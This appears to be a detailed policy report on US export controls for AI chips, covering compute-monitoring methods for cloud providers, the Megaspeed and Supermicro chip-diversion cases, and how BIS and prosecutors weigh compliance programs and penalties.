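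The industry's association also objects to the bill because it fears that American companies would lose exports, and a foreign buyer might well prefer a Huawei chip to one that reports back to a vendor in California. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable verification would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets. They develop location technology and would profit from the bill, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state news agency's summary of an NBC report.

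The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. The package very probably includes the Chip Security Act, because Senator Jim Banks said that it contains legislation from Tom Cotton, among others (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026), and Cotton introduced the act in the Senate.

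Requiring chip makers to collect locations matters because General Prohibition Ten gives them a reason not to. A maker that receives a signal from Shenzhen can no longer service the rack that sent it. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would also require exporters to tell BIS when they have credible information that a chip has been moved or tampered with.

Even a perfect location check would not reveal remote access. If a company in Shenzhen rents a rack in Kuala Lumpur, the check will correctly place the chips in Kuala Lumpur, and only the operator can see who is logging in.

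### What a cloud provider sees without reading anything

Heim and Egan (2023) argued in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that a cloud provider, unlike a chip seller, can see how much compute each customer uses. Most of what the provider needs for this already exists in its billing and operations.

| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
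|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Who signed the contract, who pays and from which country | Who stands behind the customer, and who really uses the account |
| Order | The number and type of chips, and whether fast links join them into one cluster | What the cluster is for |
| Chip-hours | The most calculations the customer could have done | Whether they went into one model or a hundred |
| Network traffic | How much data goes in and out, and to how many addresses | What the data contains, and who is behind an address |
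| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and in what rhythm | What they are computing |

The bill gives a useful upper limit. A customer that rents 300 B200s for 90 days can do at most

300 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ calculations

where 2.25 × 10¹⁵ is the number of 16-bit calculations one chip can do in a second and 7.8 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 90 days. The customer cannot have trained a model on these chips that needed more than that. It might have trained a smaller one, or it might have let the chips sit idle.

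Network traffic gives a vendor clues about what kind of work a customer is running. Heim and Egan point out that a cluster training a model exchanges a lot of data among its own chips and little with the outside world. A cluster running a finished model for the public (called inference) constantly sends answers to many different addresses, and its load often dips at night.

They concluded that providers would likely notice any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's AI order. Such a run needs at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days and would have cost at least $350 million at 2023 prices, so the customer would have to negotiate with the provider well in advance. This is convincing for runs of that size, but the new remote-access control starts at 334 B200s, which have less than one-sixtieth of the TPP of 48,000 H100s. An order of that size, about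 42 servers, might get no more attention than any other.

None of these records show the purpose of the work, the data that goes into a model or what the model can do afterwards. The provider can ask for the purpose, but Heim and Egan acknowledge that the answer can be difficult to verify.

### Can a provider tell that a customer is training a model?

Several recent studies have tried to recognize training from physical signals alone. In training, unlike inference, the chips compute corrections to the model after each pass through the data. Computing the corrections takes about twice as much computation as the pass itself, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

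In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they collected nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. A program trained on these readings distinguished AI training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it was nearly as accurate on chip models that were not in its training data.

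This is an impressive result for free readings, but about 3 percent of non-training work triggered a false alarm. A provider that applied the test once to a thousand customers who train nothing would wrongly suspect about thirty of them. Rahman and Tajdari also let an "evader" disguise training over five rounds while they improved the detector. The hardest disguises were designed by someone who knew how the detector worked. The improved detector caught only 43 to 87 percent of cases that used one of these disguises if it had not seen that disguise before. It did much better on training spread over several chips, which large models need.

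The readings also come from software, so anyone who controls that software can fake them. A customer usually controls only its own programs, but some providers rent out whole machines and leave the operating system to the customer.

A meter outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded seventeen language models and twenty-five other programs for five seconds at a time, and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and a detector trained on other disguises still caught most of them. How well the method works on other chips is unknown. Someone would also have to fit and guard a probe on each machine,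 which is a serious obstacle for a government inspector but a smaller one for a cloud provider, which owns the machines.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single power meter for the whole building could detect training. Chips training a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. The method tracks this rhythm even when its timing drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a main training run. A day has 288 such recordings, so a provider would get about three false alarms a day unless it combined them. In a test that combined a day's recordings, training with the most effective disguise still went undetected in 13 percent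 of runs, but it needed 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and they had to invent their own model of how inference draws power. Their method detects any regular rhythm in power draw, so a large batch of non-training work could trigger it. A battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth the rhythm away. Some evidence from real data centers does suggest that training and inference draw power differently. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity to spare because the chips peak together, while inference left about 21 percent.

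Telling one kind of model from another is harder. Rahman and Tajdari describe a method called WAVE that distinguishes families of inference work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. But it reads much more detailed counters and would make a one-hour job take 13 to 54 hours, which no commercial customer would accept.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two are converging, as developers make finished models more capable by letting them compute longer before answering. The current American rule, § 744.24, covers compute above its threshold for Chinese customers whether they train models or run them, with an exclusion for commercial recommender systems.

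### Applying the signals to recommender systems

The studies above don't show whether a customer's work falls under that exclusion. Companies train recommender systems too, so correctly detecting training gives the provider no information relevant to the license.

Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 1,000 B200s from the Norwegian operator and states that all of them rank products. The company has a real shop with millions of users, and the load on most of the chips rises in the evening, when people shop. If it uses 400 of the chips to train a language model, those alone have a TPP of

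400 × 36,000 = 14,400,000

which is above the threshold. The racks would show the steady rhythm of training, but they might show much the same rhythm if the company were updating its recommender.

Traditional recommender systems keep enormous tables of users and products in memory and do comparatively little arithmetic, so a vendor might be able to distinguish them from language models by measuring memory use and power. But some companies now build recommenders with the same transformer design that language models use, which probably makes the two much harder to tell apart. Such a test would need to be tried on both kinds of system before anyone relied on it.

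The operator would do better to ask the customer how many chips it uses for each task and compare the answer with the size of the customer's business. It could also check the news for the customer's product announcements. If the customer announces a new chatbot and, as far as the operator knows, rents no other advanced chips, the announcement is a stronger red flag than any power reading.

### Where the provider loses sight

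Confidential computing uses hardware features to encrypt a customer's data and programs while the chip is working on them, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much power they draw.

Resale causes more trouble because the vendor can't tie its measurements to a particular person. If a reseller has fifty customers on one account, a power meter may show that somebody is training a model, but not which customer.

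A customer can also divide its work among several providers, each of which sees an unremarkable share. Heim and Egan suggested a partial remedy called private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies compare lists and learn only which names appear on both. Providers could use it to compare customers close to a threshold without giving competitors their customer lists. The technique works well when a customer uses the same name everywhere, but it would miss a group that rents through a different subsidiary each time unless the providers compared beneficial owners. It would also miss computing rented from providers that did not take part. Section 744.24 does not require providers to make these comparisons.

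### Should providers look closer?

Providers could learn much more by reading their customers' code and data, but many customers would object for good reasons. A developer's model weights and training methods may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of the largest cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, build models that compete with their customers' models. Customers may also hold medical records or private messages that they have promised to protect. Any tool that lets a provider's staff read customers' code and data also gives hackers and dishonest employees a way to read them.

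Heim and Egan expected intrusive requirements to provoke an industry backlash and drive customers away from American providers, so they recommended relying on abstract measures that providers already have, such as chip-hours and cluster type. This is largely right for § 744.24, because the license requirement depends on where the customer's parent has its headquarters and how much compute the customer receives. Ownership records and invoices are usually much better evidence of these facts than the customer's files.

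Metadata can still reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals like the ones they use to recover the structure and weights of models, and to reconstruct users' text. One power reading per second probably reveals very little, but a recording with ten million per second may amount to a trade secret. A provider that keeps such recordings would have to protect them as carefully as the customer's own files.

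Metadata is least useful for identifying dangerous models. A model that helps a chemist plan a synthesis and a model that writes advertisements can be the same size, run on the same chips and draw the same power. Customers might one day be able to prove certain facts about their work without revealing the rest, but the hardware for this is still in early design. For now, a provider that wants to know what a model can do has to ask the developer or test the model.

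## Two cases about who knew: Megaspeed and Supermicro

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). American investigators want to know whether some of those chips went to China. A co-founder of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, is awaiting trial on charges of helping to divert servers to China. By late November 2026, American prosecutors had charged neither company. In both cases someone went to look at the hardware, so the cases also show how much a vendor or a government can learn from a visit.

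### Megaspeed up to June 2025

The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while watching for diverted chips, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department published on November 17, 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). The earliest contact with Nvidia that the statement mentions is a May 2025 request for records of the company's direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The government may therefore have suspected a very large customer for months without Nvidia knowing.

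The group's names were another possible warning sign. When BIS eventually put Megaspeed on the Entity List, it gave "7Road International" as another name for the group's Singaporean and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). 7Road is also the name of a Chinese games company. The shared name doesn't prove that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, but a seller that came across it would have needed to trace the ownership. Sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies already required a license, even if they were in Malaysia, and an honest mistake was no defense.

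In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, discussed the case at a press conference on March 3. From that date, anyone selling servers through Singapore had fair warning, though not necessarily about Megaspeed.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and said that customers monitored themselves carefully. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren attacked these statements in a letter to Commerce (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They noted that Singapore was already investigating, that Malaysia's imports of AI chips had risen by more than 3,000 percent in a year, and that newspapers had described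 Chinese engineers flying to Malaysia with hard drives. They also reminded Commerce that "self-blinding" does not protect a company under BIS's guidance.

The letter is a good answer to what Huang said, but it is weaker proof of knowledge, because knowledge has to concern a particular sale. Malaysia was building a lot of data centers, which would explain much of the rise in imports, and the engineers with the hard drives apparently used chips that stayed where they were. The request for records is more important because it named one customer. The departments give only the month of the request, so it is unclear whether Nvidia had received it when Huang spoke, around May 17.

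After that request, Nvidia clearly had a red flag. In June 2025 it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On June 24 BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Alice Huang, then its chief executive, present. Singaporean police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) calls the visit a voluntary check and says it was how Singapore first learned of American interest in the company. The American and Singaporean governments had thus been investigating the same company separately for about four months. Neither government reported what the agents found.

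### After the "no sell" listing

A "no sell" list is a company's own policy. It binds Nvidia's salespeople, but not the server makers and distributors through which most of its chips reach data centers.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's findings from Malaysian trade records. In November 2025, five months after the listing, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a newer version of Blackwell. They were worth about $787 million, or about $45,000 each, and would fill more than 240 racks of 72. Nvidia says that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, that the ban still applies, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components.

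Both accounts can be true. The chips are unlikely to have been in a distributor's warehouse when the ban began, because the first GB300 racks reached customers only in July 2025. It seems more likely that a hardware partner bought them from Nvidia and resold them. Unless Nvidia had told its partners about the listing, they had no special reason to refuse Megaspeed, but a partner that had been told and shipped anyway ignored an obvious warning sign. To make the ban effective, Nvidia would have had to write it into its contracts with server makers and check where their racks went.

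The imports could also have been lawful. In November 2025 an ordinary sale to Malaysia needed no license, and Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List. A seller would have broken the law if Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, or if the seller knew that the chips would then go to a prohibited user. Otherwise the seller broke only Nvidia's policy.

Nvidia has given different explanations of its dealings with Megaspeed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut the company off and was told it did not. Around August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang. On November 10, 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. The reason for the ban matters legally. If Nvidia stopped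 selling because it suspected diversion, the ban is evidence of what it believed in June 2025, and every later dealing with Megaspeed looks worse. If it stopped because of bad publicity, it has admitted very little.

Nvidia cannot easily say that news of Singapore's detention of Alice Huang never reached its senior managers. In late summer 2025 Teter, its general counsel, called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of chip controls, to ask whether BIS had a role in the detention. Showing that Nvidia knew of the detention therefore doesn't require adding up what scattered employees knew.

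### Counting the chips

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia also told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said, without giving a number, that it had checked more warehouses holding hardware missing from the earlier count. It told officials in Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

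Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count for US officials of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. At the November price, $4.8 billion would buy

4,800,000,000 ÷ 45,000 ≈ 107,000 chips

and older chips cost less, so Megaspeed probably bought more than that. The gap was still perhaps a third or more of everything it bought. Nvidia may have made an honest mistake, since its partners hold the records of their own sales. But without a complete count, it had no basis for saying that everything was in its place. The EAR also prohibits misleading statements to BIS during an investigation, which is a good reason to ask the partners before answering.

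The warehouses deserve more attention than they have received. Advanced chips lose value quickly, so a company that has paid $45,000 for one normally wants to run it soon. Hardware in storage may be waiting for a building or a power connection, or it may be waiting to be shipped elsewhere. It would have been useful here to ask BIS's question about power and cooling, namely which building the servers were for and when it could run them.

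Megaspeed says that it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously", that it has cooperated with US authorities, and that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports. It has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. A complete inventory with serial numbers could settle much of the dispute if inspectors can establish that the numbers belong to real chips.

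### What Singapore could prove

The servers that Singapore's police were investigating passed through the country on their way to Malaysia without entering its market. To show that someone had lied about where they were going, the police needed records from the servers' origin and final destination, so they asked the United States and other governments for help.

Singaporean officials particularly wanted information about Supermicro, which they describe as relevant to the investigation. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the company "provided limited cooperation". The officials raised this with the Americans on July 7, 2025, and have repeated their request several times since September 2025, with little result.

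In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations, but judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began.

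This outcome doesn't clear Megaspeed, because the decision concerned one person and the police were missing foreign records. It also doesn't show that chips reached China. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its police were investigating whether anyone had made a false declaration in Singapore. If a buyer told the truth there and diverted the servers later, that would be a matter for the United States.

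### November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026. He had admitted an affair with Alice Huang, and Nvidia's board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. China denies the espionage claims, and Singapore did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage.

For export control, the relationship matters only as a possible source of information about a customer. Some courts treat a company as knowing what an executive learned outside work, if it concerns matters within the executive's duties. A company whose executive hears in private that a customer has moved its servers to China would therefore take a legal risk by continuing to sell to that customer. Neither the board nor the government suggested in their November statements that Jensen Huang had heard anything like this. The board's committee is still investigating.

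On November 23 the board unanimously reinstated him. Nvidia announced that the directors were satisfied with his candor and, based on input from senior US officials, saw no risk to national security. The company also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and began looking for its first chief compliance officer. A compliance officer could help with the problem of the November imports if the job covers what server makers do with Nvidia's chips.

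On the same day, BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not claim that any diversion had happened. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

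The listing makes a seller's beliefs about diversion mostly irrelevant for shipments to these companies. Anyone who sends them a chip, or even a spare part, now needs a license, which BIS expects to refuse. But BIS has suspended its rule extending the list to companies that listed firms own, so a new Megaspeed subsidiary with a different name would not automatically be covered. A seller would have to ask who owns it to recognize the connection.

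### Supermicro

Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment, unsealed on March 19, 2026, of three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked for it in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Police arrested Liaw and Sun that day, and Chang was still a fugitive. Liaw pleaded not guilty and denies the charges.

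Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, with false documents to support the orders. The servers then went to China by an indirect route. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) puts the scheme at $2.5 billion, while Banks and Warren give about $510 million. The larger figure appears to cover everything the Southeast Asian company bought, and the smaller one the servers that prosecutors have traced to China.

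According to prosecutors, the conspirators filled a storage site with dummy servers to pass audits, including those by Supermicro's own compliance staff. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies.

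If this is true, the compliance staff did much of what BIS recommends. They visited the customer, counted the machines and compared the numbers, and they were deceived. Nobody could call that willful blindness. But the check tested only whether a box with the right sticker was in the room. Suppose the buyer claims to be running 100 servers with eight B200s each. At two kilowatts a chip, they need

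100 × 8 × 2 kW = 1,600 kW

or more than a million kilowatt-hours a month. The auditor could read the electricity meter, or pick ten servers at random and have each of them run a test program. A dummy can't do either. If the buyer says that the servers are in storage, the auditor should ask why, as with Megaspeed's warehouses.

Liaw is a harder problem for Supermicro's lawyers, because his knowledge would normally count as the company's. He was a senior executive and sat on the board until he resigned the day after the indictment. The company said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies, that it had put its two employees on leave and that it had ended its relationship with Sun. In effect it presents itself as a victim, which would help if Liaw had acted entirely against the company's interests. But Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, said the scheme's purpose was "to drive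 sales and generate revenues", and at least some of those sales were Supermicro's.

Supermicro has a better argument than Amplifier Research, which had never audited its export manager. Supermicro had a compliance team, and the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with fakes to deceive it. That is a good reason for leniency, but it does not mean the company lacked knowledge if one of its directors had it.

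Singapore's complaint is relevant to a later period. From the summer of 2025 at the latest, Supermicro had reason to know that foreign police suspected fraud in sales of its servers. Its limited cooperation may be innocent, since American companies often hesitate to give records to foreign police without a legal order. But a company with that warning should have reviewed its sales in the region, whether or not it shared the results.

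The case has grown since March. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to cover up exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that they include two Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager. If a court convicts the manager, Nvidia will face the same question about one employee's knowledge. On October 8 Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice. Patel reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, because his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might help the defense. A company can receive a subpoena as a witness, so the subpoena does not show that prosecutors intend to charge Supermicro.

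### Whom prosecutors charge

According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, six chip-smuggling investigations under the present Trump administration have led to charges against 17 defendants. Janford Realtor, a Florida front company, never sold any real estate. The four defendants in that case allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers. In Operation Gatekeeper, Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, and prosecutors charged two other men, Axios (2025) reported.

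| Case | Defendants | Their place in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Its two operators | Exporter |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | Hsu, his company Hao Global, and two other men | Exporter and alleged helpers |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Four people | Front company, and an electronics dealer in Alabama who supplied it |
| Supermicro, New York | Liaw, Chang and Sun | A server maker's co-founder, employee and contractor |
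| Singapore's server cases | Four people and four companies | Buyers and others involved in the purchases |
| Taiwan's indictment | Nine people | Reportedly employees of Nvidia and Supermicro, among others |

Every company on the list is small or part of Singapore's cases. Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose hardware the smugglers wanted, are not listed as defendants, and neither is Supermicro.

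The word "willfully" explains much of this. People who relabel chips as adapters or move stickers with a hair dryer make it easy to prove that they knew they were breaking the law. A vendor that accepted a bad certificate has usually left no comparable evidence. The vendor's position in the supply chain matters too. When Nvidia sells chips to Supermicro in California, or a dealer in Alabama sells them to a company in Florida, the sale does not take the chips out of the country. The intermediary makes the unlawful export, and the vendor is liable only if it knew the export would happen. The Alabama dealer is a defendant because prosecutors say he knew.

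Knowledge in large companies is also spread among employees. Courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees knew, so prosecutors look for one person who knew enough. They say they found one in the Supermicro case. Prosecutors can convict a vendor this way, as they did with Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

A vendor's records can also help investigators, as Nvidia's sales records helped Commerce look into Megaspeed. In Singapore, the charges of fraud by false representation allege that the seller was lied to. That is awkward if someone senior at the seller knew the truth, which may be one reason Singapore's police wanted Supermicro's records so badly.

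Some of the pattern may be temporary. Prosecutors tend to charge individuals first, because people can flee and those who plead guilty can testify against others. Cases against companies take longer and often end in a negotiated settlement. The list could look different in two years, especially after Liaw's trial.

The public evidence is enough to explain why Nvidia has escaped criminal charges so far. It shows that the company asked too little of its partners, which is some way short of willfulness. A less comfortable explanation is that officials are reluctant to charge Nvidia because the United States depends on it and wants its chips to dominate the world market. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reports that lawmakers are asking whether the company skirted the rules, and the board's account of consulting senior officials before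 reinstating Jensen Huang will strengthen this suspicion among them.

The pattern does weaken deterrence. Front companies are cheap to replace, and a smuggler who goes to prison leaves behind a market in which others can earn the same money. Vendors have much more to lose, and they are the only ones in a position to check every large order. BIS does not need a criminal case to reach them. Supermicro exported the servers itself, so if they were going to China without a license, it could face a civil penalty even if everyone but the conspirators acted in good faith. The maximum is twice the value of the transactions:

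2 × $510 million = $1.02 billion

BIS would almost certainly seek a smaller penalty from a company that its own executive had deceived. Other server makers would learn from the size of the reduction how much their own audits could lower a penalty.

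## What a compliance program is worth when the law is broken

If BIS ever fines Supermicro, the company will point out that its compliance staff went to count the servers. American authorities give companies some credit for a compliance program, meaning the rules, staff, checks and records used to prevent and detect violations. The program can affect whether officials bring a case, what penalty they set, and whether they impose a monitor, an outsider who checks on the company for a few years at its expense.

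### How BIS calculates a penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settles most of its civil cases, using the method in its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations. When BIS finds an apparent violation, it can close the file, send a warning letter, require training or other corrective steps without a fine, seek a civil penalty, bar the company from exporting, or refer the case to prosecutors. Under the guidance, isolated mistakes and simple carelessness often lead to a letter or no action if there are no aggravating factors.

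If BIS seeks a fine, the starting amount depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported the violation itself. The director of BIS's enforcement office decides whether a case is egregious, mainly by considering whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the violation harmed national security or foreign policy.

Suppose a server maker sells racks for $10 million to a Malaysian operator without a license, and the operator's parent company turns out to be in Shenzhen. The legal maximum is $20 million, twice the value of the sale, and the starting amount has four possible ceilings:

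| | The server maker reported the sale | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious:** a clerk misread the ownership records | Half the sale price: up to $5 million | The sale price: up to $10 million |
| **Egregious:** a sales director knew about the parent and hid it | Half the legal maximum: up to $10 million | The legal maximum: up to $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the starting amount up or down for other factors, but never above $20 million. Reporting a violation halves the ceiling in both rows. A company that reports its sales director's fraud faces the same ceiling as one that chooses not to report its clerk's mistake.

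For cheap goods, the maximum legal penalty is a fixed sum, which was $364,992 in 2024. The penalty for supplying a $50,000 spare part for a diverted rack could therefore be more than seven times the part's price.

Cloud providers face an unsettled question about value. The guidelines say that for leased goods the transaction value will generally be the value of the lease. Suppose a Chinese tenant rents 500 B200s for three months at $3 an hour each:

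500 × 2,190 hours × $3 ≈ $3.3 million

BIS treats taking on a large new Chinese tenant as a transfer of the chips under § 744.24, although the provider is selling computing time. If BIS bases the penalty on the rent, the maximum is about $6.6 million. If it uses the value of the chips, which might be more than $20 million, the maximum could exceed $40 million.

### Where the program comes in

The compliance program is one of the factors BIS uses to adjust the amount from the table, and it can count for or against the company. BIS considers whether a program existed at the time of the violation, whether it suited the company's risks, and whether it uncovered the problem. A program the company sets up afterwards counts separately, as a remedy. Other mitigating factors are exceptional cooperation and the likelihood that BIS would have granted a license.

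The guidelines attach no percentage to any of these factors, so a company cannot calculate in advance how much its program will reduce a penalty. If the program finds a significant violation and the company deliberately does not disclose it, BIS treats the nondisclosure as an aggravating factor.

A compliance program probably matters most because it can change which penalty ceiling applies. A company can report only the violations it has found, and a server maker that never reviews its customers' ownership will not discover that a customer's parent company is in Shenzhen before BIS does. Regular checks also make it harder for a sales director to hide a customer for years, and for BIS to call the company reckless. In the example, the best and worst outcomes differ by $15 million, before BIS considers the program itself as a factor.

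### How prosecutors judge a program

The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to ask whether a program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with the chip-design company Cadence shows what this means in an export case. It requires Cadence to have, among other things:

- checks on new customers, and periodic reviews of existing ones;
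- technical controls that cut off a customer's access to sensitive technology;
- a senior executive in charge who can report directly to the board and has enough staff and independence;
- a confidential way for employees to report violations;
- discipline for violations, and incentives to comply;
- regular tests of whether the program works.

Prosecutors also reward self-disclosure. In 2025, the policy of the Justice Department's National Security Division, which oversees criminal export cases, was that a company could normally expect to avoid prosecution and a fine if it reported a potentially criminal violation to the division, cooperated fully and fixed the causes. The company still had to give up its profits from the violation, and reporting only to BIS was not enough. In March 2026 the department adopted a single policy for nearly all its criminal cases against companies, under which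 prosecutors decline to charge a company that meets the same conditions unless there are aggravating circumstances.

That exception could easily cover AI chips. The division's 2025 policy treated especially sensitive goods, large profits and senior managers' involvement as aggravating factors. A vendor that found it had sold thousands of advanced chips to a Chinese military laboratory would therefore have much less assurance of leniency than one that had shipped a few restricted sensors.

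### Cadence

The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put it on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American parts to build supercomputers that the US government believed were simulating nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Between 2015 and 2020, the subsidiary made 56 unlicensed sales and loans worth about $45.3 million.

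The evidence that Cadence employees knew who the customer was is unusually clear. On the day of the listing, the company's export control officer emailed staff that sales to the university would now need licenses. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the customer's name as CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed the equipment on the university's campus, and one called the site a "military based campus".

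Other warnings reached people outside the Chinese sales team, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025). In 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told a colleague that CSCC made chips for TianHe, the supercomputer that had put the university on the list. CSCC was also slow to pay, so Cadence's finance staff looked into its credit. In April 2020 a credit manager called CSCC an "interesting internet phenomena" because they could find nothing about it in English or Chinese. A vice president in finance suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead, and Cadence exported another $15.6 million in goods to it. The finance staff treated the lack of information as a credit problem and never told the people responsible for export controls.

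Until 2019, Cadence had only one export control officer. That officer trained employees, including some who later hid the customer's identity, to report red flags. In 2020, new rules on military customers prompted a wider review, which quickly found the university's email addresses in CSCC's customer records. Cadence cut CSCC off that September.

Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with close ties to both CSCC and the university. It obtained a signed assurance that Phytium would not support military products or let listed organizations use the tools, but a deputy general counsel wrote in an email that Cadence knew the two customers were related. BIS charged the transfer of software and chip designs under General Prohibition Ten because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were unlawful. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March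 2021, a month after receiving a subpoena from BIS.

Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy in July 2025. These were the penalties:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million |
| Forfeiture of the proceeds | $45.3 million |
| BIS civil penalty | $95.3 million |
| Less the amounts each agency credited for payments to the other | −$72.5 million |
| **Total to pay** | **about $140.6 million** |

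The maximum criminal fine for Cadence was twice the gain from the offense, or $90.6 million. Prosecutors took off 20 percent, about $18.1 million, because the company cooperated and improved its compliance program. Cadence had hired more compliance staff, screened its customer databases and formalized its training. It had also given investigators key documents, including unfavorable ones, and agreed to extend the time limits for bringing charges.

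Cadence received no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not reported the violations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, it also did not get full cooperation credit because it had not taken the initiative to obtain certain employee messages or arrange interviews with some staff in China. Because Cadence had a new compliance program and promised to report on it every year for three years, prosecutors decided it did not need a monitor. BIS required two internal audits.

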